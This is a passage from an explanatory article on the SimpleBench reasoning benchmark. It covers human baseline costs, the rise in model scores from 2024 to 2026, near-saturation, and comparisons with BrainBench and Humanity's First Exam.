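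A good baseline for SimpleBench would need far fewer people than H-ARC did. About 85 people answering 25 questions each would give ten answers per question. At the $15 an hour that Ying and colleagues paid, and allowing an hour per person, the testing would cost less than $1,300. The standard error would fall to about 1.2 points, even with the spread in ability assumed earlier. The harder problem may be keeping the questions private, since 85 strangers working online could copy them. Testing people in person would reduce that risk but cost more.

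### Why nine people were enough in 2024

At launch, the baseline only had to support the claim that ordinary people did much better than the best model. Even with the larger standard error for the human figure, the 42-point gap was more than eight times its standard error of about 5 points. Chance variation in a sample of nine people could not plausibly explain a gap that large, so spending thousands of dollars on a more exact figure would not have changed the conclusion.

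Bias in the choice of participants would have had to be extreme to erase people's lead over o1-preview. If a larger study lowered SimpleBench's human baseline by 7.6 points, as H-ARC did with the earlier estimate for ARC's easier half, the new figure would be 76.1%, still 34 points above o1-preview. But it would be slightly below the 76.4% that SimpleBench listed for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in November 2025, when people still appeared to have a comfortable lead.

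## What the scores from 2024 to 2026 show

Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 76.4% came a little over halfway through a two-year climb. In that time the best SimpleBench score went from half the human baseline to slightly above it. These were the main steps, dated by each model's release:

| Model | Company | Released | AVG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | Anthropic | February 2025 | 46.4% |
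| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | Google | March 2025 | 51.6% |
| o3 (high) | OpenAI | April 2025 | 53.1% |
| Claude 4 Opus | Anthropic | May 2025 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | Google | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 86.6% |

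The scores up to November 2025 come from the leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. The next two come from Doroshenko's newsletter, *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The last comes from Tabbit's SimpleBench page, which also lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, 0.1 percentage points lower.

Tabbit's figures, from 8 September, are unverified, but the SimpleBench team's own edits support the main point. By 21 November 2026 the team had crossed out "Still Surpasses" in the title *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, along with the clause in the introduction that said people outscored every tested model. By then it had been unclear for some months whether people still did.

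### Is progress slowing down?

The top score rose 14 points in under six months when Gemini 3 Pro Preview overtook the previous leader, but only 5.5 points in the following seven months. Progress slowed partly because a model that already gets most questions right has few points left to gain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues, of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, use an S-shaped curve to allow for this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025):

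score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The curve is steepest there and flattens towards 0% and 100%. Ignoring lucky guesses, the rise from 76.4% to 81.9% takes the same gain in capability on this curve as a rise from 41.7% to 50%.

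Progress still slowed between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Fable 5. The earlier rise on the same curve, from 62.4% to 76.4%, was twice as large and took less time. Progress then sped up again, with a slightly larger gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in three months.

The test is also getting worse at distinguishing the best models. In November 2025 the top five scored between 60.0% and 76.4%. In September 2026 the top five on Tabbit's list scored between 81.9% and 86.6%, with a standard error of more than two points on each score. SimpleBench is close to what researchers call saturation, the point at which top models score so high that a test no longer separates them.

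### Why some strong models scored low

Many benchmarks rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of that agreement is because newer models beat much older ones at nearly everything. Comparing models of about the same age is more informative, and SimpleBench produced some odd results in those comparisons.

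SimpleBench scores can be compared with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number using the method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The index values below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and the six models are ones whose SimpleBench scores and ECI values clearly disagree.

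| Model | Type | ECI | SimpleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | small reasoning model | 141.5 | 22.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | small reasoning model | 140.7 | 22.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | no reasoning training | 137.6 | 34.5% |
| o1-mini | small reasoning model | 136.6 | 18.1% |
| o1-preview | reasoning model | 135.8 | 41.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | no reasoning training | 134.3 | 41.4% |

The two models with the lowest index values have the two highest SimpleBench scores. Small differences on the index mean little, so o1-mini and o1-preview are effectively tied on it, but o1-preview scored more than twice as high as o1-mini on SimpleBench.

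Model size is one likely reason. Each larger OpenAI model scored higher than its "mini" relative. o3 scored 53.1% and o4-mini 38.7%, and GPT-4o also scored higher than GPT-4o mini. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so their relative sizes can only be inferred from their names. Size seems to matter less among Meta's models, whose sizes are published. Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) as Llama 3.3 70B, but it scored only three points higher. The smaller Llama was also newer, which may have narrowed the gap.

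Reasoning training also raised scores, by about 12 or 13 points in three cases. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its ordinary model V3, and R1 scored 30.9% compared with V3's 18.9%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 went from 26.3% to 39.6% in its Thinking version, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 18.9% to 30.7%. Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o1 more time to reason helped much less. The standard prompt already asks ordinary models to think step by step, so the larger gains probably come from learning to reason well rather than just writing more.

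The SimpleBench paper attributes GPT-4o's poor result to tuning for maths and coding. That would also fit the low scores of o3-mini and o1-mini, which were both strong in those subjects for their size. But DeepSeek also trained R1 heavily on maths and coding problems, and R1 improved, so such training doesn't seem to do harm by itself. A small model may become very good at algebra this way while still knowing too little about everyday objects and relationships, and its skill at algebra may raise its score more on a general index than on SimpleBench.

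None of these explanations accounts for the improvement in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 27.5% in its June 2024 version and 41.4% in its October version. Neither version had reasoning training, and both held the same place in Anthropic's range, so Anthropic changed something else that mattered, possibly the training data. The weakness of cheaper models also didn't last. By September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, had reached 82.4%.

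### Who uses the scores

Epoch AI lists SimpleBench on its benchmark hub, and Ho and colleagues included it when they built the index. Their dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. By June 2026, Epoch AI had expanded the index to 41 benchmarks. Because the index includes SimpleBench, the table above probably understates how much SimpleBench differs from the other benchmarks. Any mistake in Philip's private runs would also affect the index, but not by much, since SimpleBench is only one of about 40 benchmarks.

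Newsletters mainly report which model ranks first. On 11 June 2026 Doroshenko listed SimpleBench among twelve benchmarks with a new leader and reported that Claude Fable led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.3 points. That lead is about the size of the standard error on a single model's score, so it is weak evidence that Fable was better at such questions. The SimpleBench site now sends readers to LM Council for the latest leaderboard. According to oracore.dev's *18 AI benchmarks now rank GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini*, AI Explained curates LM Council's benchmark page, where users can compare two models across 18 tests.

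The LessWrong post *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* (2026) grouped 27 benchmarks by how similarly models performed on them. SimpleBench was grouped with ARC-AGI and a test of predicting where a ball will land, which are also meant to be easy for people and hard for models, and not with exams in science and competition mathematics. The same group also contained FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, which weakens the case that SimpleBench measures something different. The post's author called the group "leftovers" and suspected that its members had little in common beyond being modern and difficult.

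Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 85% or higher* is a market where people bet play money on when a model would reach that score on SimpleBench. When the record was 62.4%, the market's headline forecast was June 2032. Fable 5.1 passed 85% in September 2026, almost six years earlier than that forecast.

It would be unfair to blame forecasters in general for this, because the market had attracted very little betting. It gave every year from 2025 to 2032 a chance of between 12% and 14%, which is close to an even split among the available answers and probably reflects a lack of considered bets. The average year implied by those odds would be around 2029, not 2032. Even so, a 12% chance for 2026 was low, given that the record score had risen by more than 20 points in nine months.

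### Are simple mistakes over?

Two newer tests suggest that they are not, though they look for different mistakes.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 short questions in 20 categories, each built around one kind of trap. In a typical question, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model must choose whether the owner should walk or sail there. The owner should sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right, and GPT-4o got 39.7%.

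In BrainBench, unlike SimpleBench, models write their own answers, and a language model marks them. Models aren't prompted for the "most realistic" answer, so the test is closer to a real conversation. BrainBench also gives scores by category, which show where a model goes wrong, while SimpleBench gives only a single average. On questions like the one about the boat, the eight models averaged 40%, and GPT-4o got none right. Guessing at random between walking and sailing would score higher, so the short distance must have misled GPT-4o consistently. When Tang translated the test into Chinese, the average fell by only 2.6 points, so the traps don't depend much on English wording.

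The category scores need more caution than the overall scores. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the results table counts 300 answers per model, which fits three runs. Each category would then have 15 answers per model, all from the same five questions. Extended thinking raised the overall scores by about three points but lowered some category scores by 20 or more, which Tang calls an "overthinking paradox". A 20-point drop is a difference of three answers and could easily be chance.

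A bigger gap is the lack of a human baseline. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but didn't test any. There are three questions that no model answered correctly, and testing a few dozen volunteers would show whether those are the best questions in the set or the worst.

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, tests the reliability of 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, many with pictures. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

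On single attempts, the top five models got 96% to 98% right. To pass a family, a model had to answer all four versions correctly in all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five passed 85.8% of families on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%.

Some drop is inevitable when one error in 16 counts as failure. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right in a family only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The top models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster in particular families. For a user, this means most simple tasks are safer than the single-attempt score implies, but a few are much less safe, and it may be hard to know in advance which ones.

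SimpleBench's average doesn't show how consistently a model answers each question. A model with an AVG@5 of 86.6% might get the same 86.6% of questions right in every run, or its mistakes might be spread across so many questions that it gets as few as 33% right in all five runs. Philip has the answers needed to calculate the actual figure and could easily publish it.

The tests also differ in their use of pictures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. SimpleBench describes every scene in words, so a model can score well without being able to count mugs in a photograph. The tests overlap little, since only 16 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam are in the category for common sense and everyday physics.

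### How far the scores apply to ordinary use

None of the three tests is a representative sample of what people ask chatbots. Philip wrote his questions to trick models. Tang drew on SimpleBench and on failures that people had reported online. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to the public.

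Fable 5.1 gets 13.4% of SimpleBench questions wrong, but it presumably does much better on ordinary questions without a trap. The scores can also overstate a model's ability, because real tasks involve pictures, long documents and missing information, and don't come with six options that include the right answer.

People can still find new traps, though it now takes some effort. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind opened a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the best models still fail.

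### The retrieval thesis, two years later

The SimpleBench team crossed out all but one of its claims. The remaining one is that memorised knowledge and approximate reasoning retrieval are "not always enough" for basic questions "just yet". This is hard to refute as worded, because it allows for progress and is consistent with any remaining mistake.

Philip's bolder claim in the Freethink essay, that models model language and not reality, is easier to test. Models trained mostly on text and then on reasoning now answer more than four in five of his questions correctly, so if this was a real barrier, it did not last. He did correctly identify one way past it, as he expected models to improve if they checked their reasoning.

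Whether the higher scores support the thesis depends on how models achieved them. Models may have learned to work through a scene, which would mean that retrieval was insufficient and something had to replace it. The gains of 12 or 13 points from reasoning training suggest this. Or models may have become better at retrieval, perhaps after training on many similar puzzles, and learned that the numbers in such a story are usually distractions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14-point gain without reasoning training leaves that possibility open. Keeping the questions private protects against memorised answers, but models can still learn patterns common to this kind of puzzle.

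The remaining failures look more like lapses than ignorance. All of the top five models on Humanity's First Exam could solve every family when they had four attempts. Tang similarly concludes that models know the boat must be present to be repaired, but don't always use that fact. This fits the "not always" in the authors' thesis better than it fits Philip's claim that models have no grasp of reality.

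Philip could help settle the matter by writing a second version of each question, with almost the same story but a different deciding fact. In the ice-cube question, for example, the pan could be in a freezer, which would make the algebraic answer, 20, correct. A model that had only learned to reject the algebraic answer would still choose 0, while a model that works out what happens in the scene should get both versions right.
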